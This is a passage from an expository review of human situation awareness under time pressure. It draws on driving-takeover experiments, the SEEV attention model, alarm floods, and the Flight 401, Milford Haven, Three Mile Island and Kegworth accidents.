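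Pressure doesn't necessarily narrow attention. *Pressure in the spotlight*, a 2026 study with preregistered hypotheses, had participants divide their time among four subtasks. Neither being monitored nor pressure over the outcome changed their scores or where they looked. In every condition, they spent about 40% of their time on the most important subtask and between 15% and 23% on each of the others. However, the pressures may have been too mild to have an effect, and neither was time pressure.

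Endsley and Jones argue that stress also reduces working memory, and they expect Levels 2 and 3 to suffer most in tasks that require people to hold and combine a lot of information. *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarises research that fits this expectation, although that research did not test stress or deadlines. Extra memory tasks reduced drivers' comprehension in a simulator, and working memory predicted how well novices did at a firefighting task that depended on projection.

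Zhou and colleagues also gave 20 people two weeks of memory training, after which their SAGAT scores in a flight simulator rose, while the scores of 18 untrained people did not change significantly. The result is encouraging, but the training might have helped people remember the answers during the freeze without making them more aware during the flight.

### Experiments that limited the time

Research on automated driving offers more direct tests, because researchers can control how much time a driver gets to take over when the car asks. The driver has often been doing something else and has to build up awareness of the traffic from very little.

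In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds relative to their own car. Accuracy improved with clip length up to about 7 seconds for the number of cars placed and up to about 12 seconds for their positions. Speed judgements were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

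Endsley counts other cars' speed as part of Level 1, but a driver needs it for Level 3. Someone who takes over after 7 seconds may know roughly where the other cars are but not which one is about to pull alongside. Participants who felt short of time were not significantly less accurate than the rest, so the feeling was a poor guide to what they had missed. Drivers probably need more time on a real road than in the experiment, because participants watched simple traffic with no other task and knew they would have to reproduce it.

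The simulator study *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* measured awareness by whether drivers anticipated a latent hazard, such as a place where a pedestrian might step out. Some drivers were in control throughout, and others took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the hazard appeared. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate the hazard as well as those who had driven throughout.

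In *The effects of takeover request lead time on drivers' situation awareness*, Tan and Zhang (2022) measured all three levels separately. Participants played a game on their phones while a computer showed video from an automated car. The car then asked them to take over for a motorway exit between 6 and 60 seconds away. Each person did this with 12 lead times. When they pressed the space bar to take over, the video stopped and they answered four questions at each level, about two nearby cars and their own car's speed and turn signal.

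The analysis covered 30 people, and overall accuracy depended significantly on lead time. The table gives simple averages of Tan and Zhang's results for groups of lead times.

| Lead time | Level 1 correct | Level 2 correct | Level 3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–14 s | 61.0% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| 16–30 s | 82.8% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| 45–60 s | 81.4% | 63.1% | 67.2% |

With more than 14 seconds, perception improved by about 22 percentage points, projection by 10 and comprehension by 4. This is the reverse of the tank example, in which projection was the easiest level to lose. The drivers had been looking at their phones, so they began with almost no Level 1 knowledge and had to use their first seconds to get it. The questions were also multiple choice, so a driver who had barely seen the car ahead could still guess from experience what it would do next, which may have kept projection scores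 up.

The type of exit alternated with the lead time, so the road layout may explain some of the differences between the averages for neighbouring lead times. Tan and Zhang also left out trials in which people missed the exit, since it was too late for their awareness to help. The pattern by level is therefore tentative and needs further experiments.

More time also stopped helping after a while, and comprehension was lowest, at 56%, with a lead time of 60 seconds. Tan and Zhang had expected that drivers with a long wait might go back to their game. They recommended a lead time of 16 to 30 seconds for awareness. Drivers also did not always use the time they had. For a given lead time, overall scores were about half a point lower for each second left before the exit when the driver took over, or about 11 points lower for 20 seconds. Some drivers thus acted before they knew enough, much as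 Keinan's students answered before they had seen all the alternatives, although the drivers were not under threat.

*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, a study by UDV, the accident research body of German insurers, found a similar gap between action and awareness in a simulator with 60 drivers. After a very distracting drive, 90% of them had switched off the automation within 7 to 8 seconds, but they took 12 to 15 seconds to first glance at the mirror and speedometer. A driver holding the wheel may look ready to an observer, or to the car's sensors, several seconds before knowing what is behind the car.

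*From balance to perception*, a 2026 experiment on visual monitoring, found that in the difficult version of the task, people's ability to shift attention made a significant difference to performance only under time pressure. Monitoring mainly concerns Level 1, so the result doesn't show whether people who shift attention easily are also better at working out what a signal means.

### How experience saves time

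An experienced operator may need much less time than a novice for the same task. If a novice needs 180 seconds and an expert 60, a limit of 120 seconds puts only the novice under time pressure. The ratio of time needed to time available is 1.5 for the novice and 0.5 for the expert.

Gary Klein's research on fire commanders suggests how they do it. He and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced commanders about difficult incidents and identified 156 decision points. In about four-fifths of these, the commander recognised the situation as a familiar type and chose an action that suited it, without comparing alternatives. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. A familiar situation brings to mind the cues that matter, what should happen next, a reasonable goal and an action that usually works. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action, and adjusts it or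 considers another if it seems likely to fail. Comprehension and much of projection happen together, which saves the time the tank operator spent working them out separately.

Interviews after the event can make decisions seem neater than they were, and commanders may not remember options they considered for a second or two. Chess offers a better check because every move is recorded. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Beth Crandall compared normal games with fast ones in which players had only seconds per move. The quality of the moves fell much less for masters than for weaker players. But in 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst reported that even grandmasters made more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones. Players can quickly recognise a good candidate move, and extra time lets them find out what is wrong with it.

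This protection depends on the situation being familiar and the cues being visible. Adams and Pew describe a range from familiar situations, which people handle almost automatically, to new ones that require slow, deliberate thought. The most awkward cases lie in between, where each part looks familiar but the parts suggest responses that may conflict. Expectations can help here. In one of Klein's cases, a commander fighting what seemed to be a kitchen fire noticed that the room was hotter and quieter than he expected. He ordered his crew out without knowing why. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. He was saved because he noticed that the situation did not match his expectations, which a person with less time or a narrower view might have missed.

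Time pressure can make such mistakes more likely because it encourages people to rely on habit and leaves less time to check whether the habit applies. A wrong diagnosis also uses up time. An expert who spends 60 of the 120 seconds treating a cracked pipe as a blocked filter has to start again with 60 seconds left. If the cracked pipe is unfamiliar, the expert can no longer rely on recognition and has to work at the novice's pace. Even if the readings are still valid, interpreting them takes 60 seconds and projecting takes 80, for a total of 140. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 2.3, which puts the expert under more time pressure than the novice was at the start.

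## Perception and how it fails under time pressure

An operator can't diagnose a fault from a reading they haven't seen. Most cockpits and control rooms have far more displays than anyone can watch at once, because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. Operators therefore sample the displays, looking at one, then the next, and assuming that the first hasn't changed much in the meantime.

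### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose a panel has 20 indicators and each look takes 1.5 seconds, including the time to move the eyes. A full round takes 30 seconds, so the operator's knowledge of any one indicator may be 30 seconds old. An operator short of time might watch only the 5 that seem most important. That shortens the round to 7.5 seconds but leaves the other 15 unseen.

Whether narrowing the scan helps depends on where warnings appear. Suppose a warning shows on one indicator for 7.5 seconds and then disappears. An operator who takes 30 seconds to check all 20 indicators has a 25% chance of looking there in time (7.5 ÷ 30). An operator who watches only five will catch the warning only if it appears on one of those five. If all 20 indicators are equally likely to show it, that chance is also 25% (5 ÷ 20), so narrowing the scan makes no difference. If 80% of warnings appear on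 the chosen five, the operator catches 80% of them, but if only 10% appear there, the operator catches 10%.

The full round has a larger advantage when faults last, because it finds all of them within 30 seconds. The narrow scan finds faults on its own five indicators sooner but never finds the others.

As a compromise, the operator can look at the five important indicators and then at one of the other fifteen, a different one each time. Each round then takes 9 seconds, and the operator checks each of the fifteen every 135 seconds. This takes little time, but the operator has to remember which indicator comes next, and a busy person easily forgets.

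### The SEEV model

Real operators don't look at displays in a fixed order. Wickens and others have developed a model called SEEV to predict where they look, based on salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into a NASA program that simulates a person at work. The formula is

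P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V.

P(AOI) is the estimated probability that the person will look at an area of interest, such as an instrument or a window. The capital letters on the right are properties of that area, and the small letters are weights that set how much each property counts. The formula has no term for time, so the last column of the table is an inference from how the four terms work.

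| Term | What it measures | Likely effect when time is short |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | How much an event stands out, from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for repeated flashing | A flashing light still attracts attention, even if a quiet gauge matters more |
| Effort (EF) | How far the eyes or head must turn, rising to a maximum of 1 at 90 degrees | Displays off to the side get fewer looks |
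| Expectancy (EX) | How often the information there changes | Steady gauges get fewer looks, so a rare failure stays hidden for longer |
| Value (V) | How much the area matters to the person's current tasks | Looks concentrate on whichever task the person thinks is most important |

A display's value depends on the importance of each task and the display's relevance to it. In an example from Gore and colleagues, a pilot rates the importance of avoiding a collision at 0.8 and of holding speed and heading at 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. The main flight display has relevances of 0 and 0.4, so its value is 0.08.

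If the pilot becomes absorbed in correcting the speed and the two importances swap, the window's value falls to 0.20 and the display's rises to 0.32. The pilot will then tend to look at the display, even though the other aircraft are as dangerous as before.

The other terms can outweigh value. Suppose all the weights are 1 and the tank operator is choosing between two gauges. A flow meter 18 degrees away has an effort of 0.2, an expectancy of 0.67 and a value of 0.5, for a total of 0.97. A drain gauge on a side panel has the maximum effort of 1, an expectancy of 0 because it almost never moves, and a value of 0.67, for a total of −0.33. A probability can't be negative, so these totals are useful only for ranking. They rank the flow meter as more likely to be checked, even though the drain gauge matters more. If haste doubles the weight on effort, the gap between the totals widens from 1.3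 to 2.1.

A flashing alarm on the drain gauge would add 4 points to its total and rank it first. But if every display on the panel is flashing, each gets the same 4, and salience no longer helps the operator choose where to look.

SEEV predicts ordinary scanning well. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how long pilots of light aircraft looked at different areas. In a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit, according to Wickens and Sebok, its predictions correlated at 0.85 with where pilots looked. These tests support the model for normal monitoring, but they don't show how the weights change when a pilot is running out of time.

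### Missing, faint, misread and forgotten information

Some failures of perception happen because the information is missing, as when a meter is broken, rather than because the person looked in the wrong place. Time pressure can have the same effect if the information takes too long to get. Suppose a tank will overflow in two minutes, and a colleague needs three to walk to a valve and report whether it is open. The operator has to decide what to do without knowing the valve's position.

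Other information is present but hard to detect. In the program that Gore and colleagues describe, perception depends on how visible an object is and how long the person looks at it. A hurried glance may be enough for a bright, simple display but not for a faint one. Looking longer helps only up to a point. In poor visibility, a pilot may detect another aircraft on the ground but be unable to read the airline's logo, however long they look.

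People also misread information because they expect something else. When an air traffic controller gives an instruction, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. A controller who expects to hear the right altitude may not notice when the pilot repeats the wrong one. A review of errors at American control centres, cited by Endsley and Rodgers, found that 20% involved mistakes in this exchange. A controller with more calls waiting may start planning the next instruction while the pilot is still speaking, which makes such a mistake easier to miss.

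Finally, people forget what they have perceived, especially after an interruption. Erik Altmann, Gregory Trafton and David Hambrick (2014) interrupted people who were working through a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people lost their place, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. The experiment did not include time pressure, but someone in a hurry may be worse off because they don't have time to recheck the last step.

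### Attentional tunnelling and missed alarms

The most common failure in the accident and incident counts was not monitoring available information. Attentional tunnelling is an extreme case, in which a person fixates on one display, fault or task and neglects others that matter.

Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 flight simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. On average, pilots missed 32% of these events. Pilots using a highway-in-the-sky display, which draws the planned route as a tunnel to fly through, missed 55% of completely unexpected events outside the window, compared with 33% without it. The display makes the route easier to follow, but it also gives pilots a reason to keep their eyes inside the cockpit, and this kind of attentional tunnelling can happen without time pressure.

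Expectation made a large difference too, but only for events outside the window. Pilots missed 50% of these when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already experienced one. They missed 41% of events inside the cockpit in both cases. Part of the difference for outside events probably came from the highway display, which more of the studies of first surprises had used.

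Pilots also missed fewer events on approach (39%) than while cruising (47%), although they usually have more to do on approach. Wickens and colleagues suggest that pilots are more vigilant near an airport. If so, vigilance can offset some of the harm from a heavier workload.

To predict misses, Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV by assuming that a pilot misses any event they haven't looked at within 7.5 seconds. The predicted miss rates had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual rates across six conditions. The model also predicted that a pilot watching a traffic display would miss 52% of completely unexpected events outside, rising to 83% if an engine failed as well. The researchers represented the demands of the engine failure by narrowing the simulated pilot's attention, so the 83% figure estimates how much such narrowing could increase misses but isn't evidence that engine failures cause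 it.

People dealing with an emergency can miss an audible alarm, even though they don't have to face it to hear it. In a 2014 experiment by Frédéric Dehais and colleagues, 28 pilots each made two simulated landings, one calm and one with a dangerous windshear, and an alarm sounded during both. All 28 noticed the alarm in the calm landing, but 11 (39%) failed to report it or respond properly during the windshear. Only three of those 11 had flown the calm landing first, so having heard the alarm recently seems to have helped.

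The windshear put the pilots under time pressure, but it also increased their workload and threatened the aircraft. The experiment can't show which of these made them miss the alarm.

Extra work doesn't always have this effect. In *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior* (Ayala, Kearns and colleagues, 2024), pilots with fewer than 350 flight hours flew a simulated circuit while responding to high-pitched tones. A tone sounded about every two seconds, and about a third were high. The pilots rated their own awareness lower with the second task, but neither their flying nor their gaze pattern changed measurably. The weather was calm, the tones were simple, and the researchers had told the pilots to put flying first. They may have had enough attention to spare, unlike a pilot fighting windshear.

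### Air traffic controllers in heavy traffic

Endsley and Rodgers's study of 20 fully qualified controllers at the Atlanta centre also shows what people keep track of when there are more aircraft than they can easily follow. The study re-created 14 errors in which a colleague had let aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the error and froze twice, two minutes before the error and at the moment it happened. During each freeze, the controllers marked on a blank map the aircraft they remembered and answered questions about them.

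An average of 12.9 aircraft were present, about 50% more than the centre's usual traffic. The controllers reported 67% of them. The table shows how much the controllers knew about the traffic, and its first four figures cover only the aircraft they had reported.

| What the controllers had to know | Correct |
|---|---|
| Altitude, within 300 feet | 59.7% |
| Heading, within 15 degrees | 48.4% |
| Whether the aircraft was turning, and which way | 35.1% |
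| Speed, within 10 knots | 28.0% |
| Which pairs were too close or soon would be | 86.2% |

As the number of aircraft rose, the controllers reported a smaller share of them and knew less about those they did report. The decline was steep beyond about eight to ten aircraft. But the number of aircraft had no significant effect on how well they identified pairs that were too close together. They seem to have kept track of the most important information at the expense of the rest, much like the operator who watches five indicators out of 20.

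With this strategy, the controllers identified only 23% of the aircraft that were still carrying out an instruction, so they could easily have missed a pilot who was doing the wrong thing. The 86% also overstates how well they did, because Endsley and Rodgers did not penalise controllers for naming pairs that were safe. Two minutes before the error, in 10 of the 14 re-creations, nobody named the pair involved. At the moment of the error, at least one of the four controllers watching still failed to identify the pair in eight re-creations. In five of those eight, they hadn't reported one or both of the aircraft at all.

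The study concerns workload more than time pressure. The controllers rated themselves more hurried at the second freeze than at the first, but their answers were not significantly less accurate. They only watched the traffic, which may also have lowered their scores. In an earlier study, trainees who directed simulated traffic themselves did better, with 73% of altitudes and 53% of speeds correct, although the traffic was different.

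Heavy traffic can't explain all the original errors either. Two occurred when the controller had only two or three aircraft in the sector. Two raters who classified the causes found that attention to other aircraft had clearly distracted the controller in five of the 14 cases. In another, the controller was distracted, forgot about an aircraft and gave an inadequate instruction.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

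At 11:34 pm on 29 December 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 approaching Miami told the tower they would have to circle. They had lowered the landing gear, but the green light that confirms the nose gear is locked had not come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) describes what followed almost second by second.

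The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the dark marsh of the Everglades. At 11:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to switch on the autopilot. The first officer took the cover off the faulty light and jammed it while trying to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into a bay below the cockpit to check the gear by eye, and an airline maintenance specialist travelling in the cockpit later went down to help. From 11:38:56 the captain and first officer spent about two minutes discussing how the cover might fit.

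During that conversation, the aircraft began to descend. At 11:40:38 a half-second chime signalled that the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned the chime, and the flight recorder shows no attempt to correct the descent.

A controller in Miami then saw a reading of 900 feet on his radar display. He knew that brief false readings were common and had no doubt that the flight was safe. At 11:41:40 he asked only how things were "comin' along out there". The crew replied that they wanted to turn back. At 11:42:05 the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft hit the ground seven seconds later, 94 seconds after the chime. Of the 176 people on board, 101 died, two of them more than a week after the crash.

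The crew had working altimeters in front of them, but the NTSB concluded that they failed to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes because the landing gear problem distracted them. The SEEV model may explain this lapse. The chime stood out only briefly, the crew expected the autopilot to hold the altitude, and they were working on the light, which left less attention for the altimeter. The controller perceived the altitude but discounted it because of what he expected.

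For most of this time, the crew were not in a hurry. They had asked to fly further west to keep working on the light, and the controller had agreed. The descent then cut the time they had, without their knowing, from as long as their fuel would last to about a minute and a half. Here, tunnelling created the time pressure, and no one felt it until seven seconds were left.

### Milford Haven

Operators can miss information as easily when there are too many alarms as when an alarm is brief. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators tried for about five hours to keep the plant running. Liquid then overfilled a drum meant to keep it out of the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe failed, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people.

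The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, found that the two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds (660 ÷ 275). If it takes five seconds to read an alarm and judge whether it matters, each operator would have needed about 688 seconds, even with the alarms split evenly between them, and had 660. The ratio of time required to time available is 1.04, not counting any time to act on the alarms.

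This was an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. An alarm is supposed to show the operator which indicator needs attention, so that the operator doesn't have to sample them all. In a flood, the operator has to sample the alarms instead. HSE's investigation summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms as a reason the operators responded less effectively.

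Another failure on the list was that the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. Fewer alarms would not have corrected this. The operators could have read the display perfectly and still been wrong about the valve. The HSE also criticised displays that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

### Alarm limits and the division of duties

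In an incident summary, IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws two lessons about alarms from Milford Haven. A plant should have no more alarms than an operator can monitor effectively, and it should have a documented response for each one. Documenting the responses makes it easier to limit the number of alarms, because one that requires no response probably shouldn't be an alarm.

Two widely used documents set rules for alarms. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, treats up to about ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, which gives an operator about a minute for each. ISA-18.2, an American standard, defines an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, and counts more than ten in ten minutes for one operator as a flood. The Milford Haven operators shared alarms arriving at a rate of 250 in ten minutes.

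Both documents also call for alarms to be prioritized. EEMUA 191 suggests giving the highest priority to about 5% of alarms. If that share had applied to the 275 alarms at Milford Haven, about 14 would have had the highest priority, or one every 47 seconds. The operators could have dealt with those first and left the others.

The arithmetic is a good reason to limit alarms, but it doesn't show that ten is the right number or that plants which meet the limit have fewer accidents. The limits are based more on industrial experience than on controlled trials. A plant that removes alarms carelessly to meet its target may also lose the only sign of a fault. It is safer to remove duplicates and messages that need no action, and to suppress alarms that follow from a fault the operator already knows about.

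Pilots usually guard against this by dividing the work, so that one always watches the flight path while another deals with the fault. *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's page on Flight 401, attributes the accident partly to an improper division of duties. The captain had given the flying to the first officer but then let him work on the light.

A second pilot could greatly reduce the number of missed events. If two pilots each missed 32% of unexpected events, the average in the simulator studies, and their misses were independent, both would miss only about 10% (0.32 × 0.32). But two pilots staring at the same light will probably miss the same descent. They need to watch different things, so the captain has to say who is watching the instruments, and that person has to stay out of the repair.

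## Comprehension and how it fails under time pressure

An operator can read every instrument correctly and still be wrong about what is happening. Experienced operators often recognise a pattern in the readings at once, as Klein's fire commanders did with the fires they faced. When they don't recognise a pattern, they have to work out how the readings fit together.

Working out what the readings mean together takes much longer as their number grows. Six readings make 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2), so at four seconds a pair, comparing them all takes a minute. Twelve readings make 66 pairs, which take nearly four and a half minutes. In practice, operators don't compare every pair, because they use a mental model to identify the comparisons that matter. This saves a lot of time, but their interpretation then depends on using the right model.

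### One pair of readings, two meanings

Suppose the gauges on a closed 100 m³ vessel show the level rising from 60 m³ to 65 m³ while the pressure falls.

One operator thinks of the vessel as a cold tank with gas above the liquid. In a cold tank, the level rises only when liquid comes in, so the operator concludes that the vessel has gained 5 m³. The operator attributes the falling pressure to gas escaping through a vent, and cuts the inflow to prevent an overflow.

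A second operator knows that the liquid is hot and close to boiling. When the pressure falls, the liquid boils and swells with bubbles. If bubbles take up 20% of the 65 m³, only 52 m³ of liquid remains and the vessel has lost 8 m³, probably through a leak that also lowered the pressure. This operator therefore increases the inflow.

Each account explains both readings, so checking the two gauges again won't settle the question. The liquid's temperature would help, because it shows whether the liquid can boil at the current pressure, but an operator with the cold-tank model has no reason to check it.

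### Four ways to misunderstand correct readings

In their 1996 count of aviation incidents, Debra Jones and Endsley classified about 20% of awareness errors as Level 2. A missing or poor mental model accounted for 6.9% of all errors, a wrong model for 6.5% and over-reliance on default values for 4.6%. The remaining 2.3% fitted none of these categories.

A person with no adequate mental model may at least realise that they don't understand. A trainee who can't explain a rising level can ask a colleague, if there is time. With only a minute left, the trainee has to guess or do whatever worked last time.

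A wrong model is harder to detect because it feels like understanding. The operator with the cold-tank model has a complete explanation and a sensible response, so nothing prompts the operator to check it. Pilots who are wrong about their autopilot's mode have a similar problem.

Default values can mislead even when they are usually right. Suppose a valve is open 98% of the time, and an alarm sounds 50% of the time when it is shut and 1% of the time when it is open. Out of 10,000 occasions, the alarm sounds 100 times with the valve shut (200 × 0.5) and 98 times with it open (9,800 × 0.01). Once the alarm has sounded, an operator who assumes the valve is open is right only about half the time. Defaults therefore tend to be least reliable in emergencies, when people have the least time to check them.

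Sometimes people have all the facts they need but never combine them. They may learn one fact before an interruption and another after it, or two people may each know only one. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, studied reports by expert pilots who had been wrong about the state of their flight. The most common causes were communication failures, missed observations and distraction. Often, a competing task distracted the crew and they missed something they needed to see. Many errors of comprehension may therefore begin as errors of perception.

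### Why the first plausible account tends to win

Under time pressure, the first plausible diagnosis has an advantage because the operator can act on it immediately. Looking for contrary evidence takes time, and an operator who finds some needs still more time to work out another explanation.

In a 1983 experiment, Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund varied the order in which people received favourable and unfavourable information about a job candidate. People under time pressure gave more weight to whatever came first. The effect was weaker when they expected to have to justify their judgements. This is more direct evidence about time pressure than Keinan's experiment with electric shocks, although judging a job candidate is very different from diagnosing a fault.

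A first diagnosis can also change what people perceive. Franziska Tschan and colleagues (2009) gave 20 groups of doctors a simulated patient whose symptoms suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Only six groups found the right one without help. The wrong diagnosis implied that the patient's two lungs should sound different. Some doctors reported hearing a difference although the sounds were identical, so they took evidence against the diagnosis as confirmation of it.

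### Jones's experiment with false pictures

Jones (1997), in *Reducing Situation Awareness Errors in Air Traffic Control*, tested how easily people give up a false picture once they have it. Jones gave controllers false information during a realistic simulation, then cues that contradicted it. For example, a controller might believe that an aircraft is a slow propeller plane and then see it overtake a jet.

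The controllers detected the error from only 35% of the contradicting cues. They detected it from 56% of the cues in which an expected event did not happen. An example would be an aircraft that does not turn when its supposed route requires it.

If each cue had an independent 35% chance of correcting a controller's mistaken picture of the situation, 65% of these controllers would still be wrong after one cue, 27% after three (0.65³) and 12% after five. A controller with little time may see only the first cue. The real figures could be worse, because explaining away one cue may make the next easier to explain away.

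Jones expected surprising events to have more effect than missing ones but found no difference between the two, so the 56% figure does not show that missing events are the best warning. She did find that bizarre cues, which clash with the person's picture of the situation, had more effect than irrelevant cues. Jones and Endsley (2000) report the same pattern on both hypotheses in *Overcoming representational errors in complex environments*. The designs are so similar that this paper may be a fuller account of the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

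The experiment shows that controllers can hold on to a mistaken understanding of a situation, but not that time pressure causes them to do so. Testing that would require giving controllers the same cues with different amounts of time.

### Three Mile Island

At 36 seconds past 4 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor was running at 97% power. Its turbine and generator shut down automatically within two seconds, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account from the President's Commission, the official inquiry. The reactor's cooling water could no longer lose heat as fast, so its pressure rose and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

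When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it meant only that the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped. The President's Commission found that the operators relied on the light and did not heed other signs of the leak, such as a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve. The valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators had a ready explanation for the heat.

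They also had two readings much like those in the vessel example. The reactor's pressure was falling while the water level was rising in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling.

The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water. Emergency pumps had started automatically after about two minutes, and the operators cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They worried about the plant "going solid", which means filling with water until no steam is left to cushion changes in pressure.

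The falling pressure had let water in the reactor boil. Steam took up space there, and water moved into the pressuriser towards the open valve at its top. The pressuriser therefore looked full while the reactor was losing water. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons escaped through the valve and a drain line, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The emergency pumps at full flow could have more than replaced the lost water.

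In training, operators learned to judge the amount of water in the reactor by the level in the pressuriser, as Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979) explained. This rule works in normal operation, when the rest of the system is full of liquid water, but fails when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser and the reactor is boiling.

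The written procedure for a stuck relief valve was little help either, because it omitted the fact that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, the block valve. The Commission also criticised the American nuclear regulator for concentrating on large pipe breaks and paying too little attention to small leaks.

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut the emergency flow because the pressuriser level was high. That reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn operators, but no warning reached Three Mile Island. Two crews at different plants made the same mistake, which suggests the fault lay more in the model they had learned than in either crew's ability.

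The operators reduced the flow within about five minutes of the first pump stopping, in the middle of an alarm flood, and about half of the reactor's core eventually melted. Time pressure may well have contributed to the decision to reduce the flow, but it is a weaker explanation for what followed, since the operators had more than two hours to reconsider.

### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing out of London on its way to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in its left engine, but the crew shut down the right engine. *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) describes the events in enough detail to compare the instrument readings with the crew's beliefs.

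| Time after the failure | Instruments and aircraft | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The aircraft shakes; the left engine's speed fluctuates and its exhaust temperature rises | Both pilots smell burning |
| 0:19 | The right engine's readings are steady | The captain orders the first officer to throttle back the right engine |
| A few seconds later | The shaking stops; the left engine's vibration reading stays at its maximum | The captain takes this as a sign that he chose correctly |
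| 2:07 | The left engine keeps running, with high vibration | The first officer shuts down the right engine |
| 7:23 | The left engine's vibration has fallen but is still above normal | The captain begins to review what happened, and radio messages interrupt him |
| 14:58 | The captain increases power, and the left engine's vibration returns to its maximum | The crew continue the approach |
| 18:44 | The left engine loses power | The crew try to restart the right engine |
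| 19:38 | The aircraft hits the ground | |

Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

Both engines had working instruments, but the vibration gauge was on the smaller of two displays and had no warning light. No fire warning sounded at first. When investigators replayed the flight data in a simulator, the left engine's speed gauge showed the clearest fluctuations. About nine seconds after they began, though, it was fairly stable for six seconds, and a pilot who glanced at it then could easily have thought the left engine was fine. The first officer told the captain, "It's the le... it's the right one," but he could not remember afterwards what he had seen, and nobody knows when either pilot looked.

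The captain looked at the engine instruments but got no clear indication. He thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and his understanding of the air conditioning led him to suspect the right engine. In some earlier aircraft, the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. In the 737-400, the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air, so smoke there was weak evidence that the right engine was at fault.

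The shaking then stopped when the crew throttled back the right engine, even though the left engine was the damaged one. They had just switched off the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, and the left engine settled at a speed 3% lower. This probably ended the surging that had shaken the aircraft.

An invented calculation shows how convincing this could be. Suppose the crew were 60% sure that the right engine was at fault, and expected the shaking to stop in 95% of cases if it was and in 5% if the left engine was. When the shaking stopped, they would have been about 97% sure (0.57 ÷ 0.59). Had they known that switching off the autothrottle would stop the shaking in 60% of the cases when the left engine was at fault, they would have been only about 70% sure (0.57 ÷ 0.81).

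The combination of shaking, noise and a burning smell was outside the pilots' training and experience. The captain had flown the 737-400 for only 23 hours and the first officer for 53. Pilots had some reason to distrust vibration monitors because older ones sometimes gave false readings, although the newer system filtered out much of the spurious vibration. But Trimble found that these pilots also went against their training by reacting too soon and throttling back the engine before taking in the readings.

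The captain chose an engine within 19 seconds, but the crew had more than 18 minutes before the left one failed. When he began his review, 11 minutes and 21 seconds remained. He got as far as recalling the vibration and smoke before air traffic control called with a new heading, a lower altitude and a change of radio frequency. The first officer then began the checklist for landing on one engine. The emergency seemed to the crew to be over, and they did not return to the review.

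Many passengers and three cabin attendants had the missing fact because they had seen signs of fire from the left engine. When the captain announced that he had shut down the right engine, many of those passengers were puzzled, but none of them told the crew. The three attendants later said they had not heard him mention the right engine.

Analysts could reasonably place the first error at Level 1, because the pilots may never have taken in the left engine's readings. Their later failure to reconsider is more clearly a Level 2 error. As at Three Mile Island, time pressure explains how the crew reached the wrong diagnosis better than why they kept it.

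### Displays that show how readings relate

Both accidents led people to look for better ways to present information. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required reactors to have a meter showing how far the cooling water is from boiling. The meter combines pressure and temperature, which operators previously had to compare themselves. In the vessel example, a meter like this would show immediately that the liquid could boil, so a rising level might not mean more liquid.

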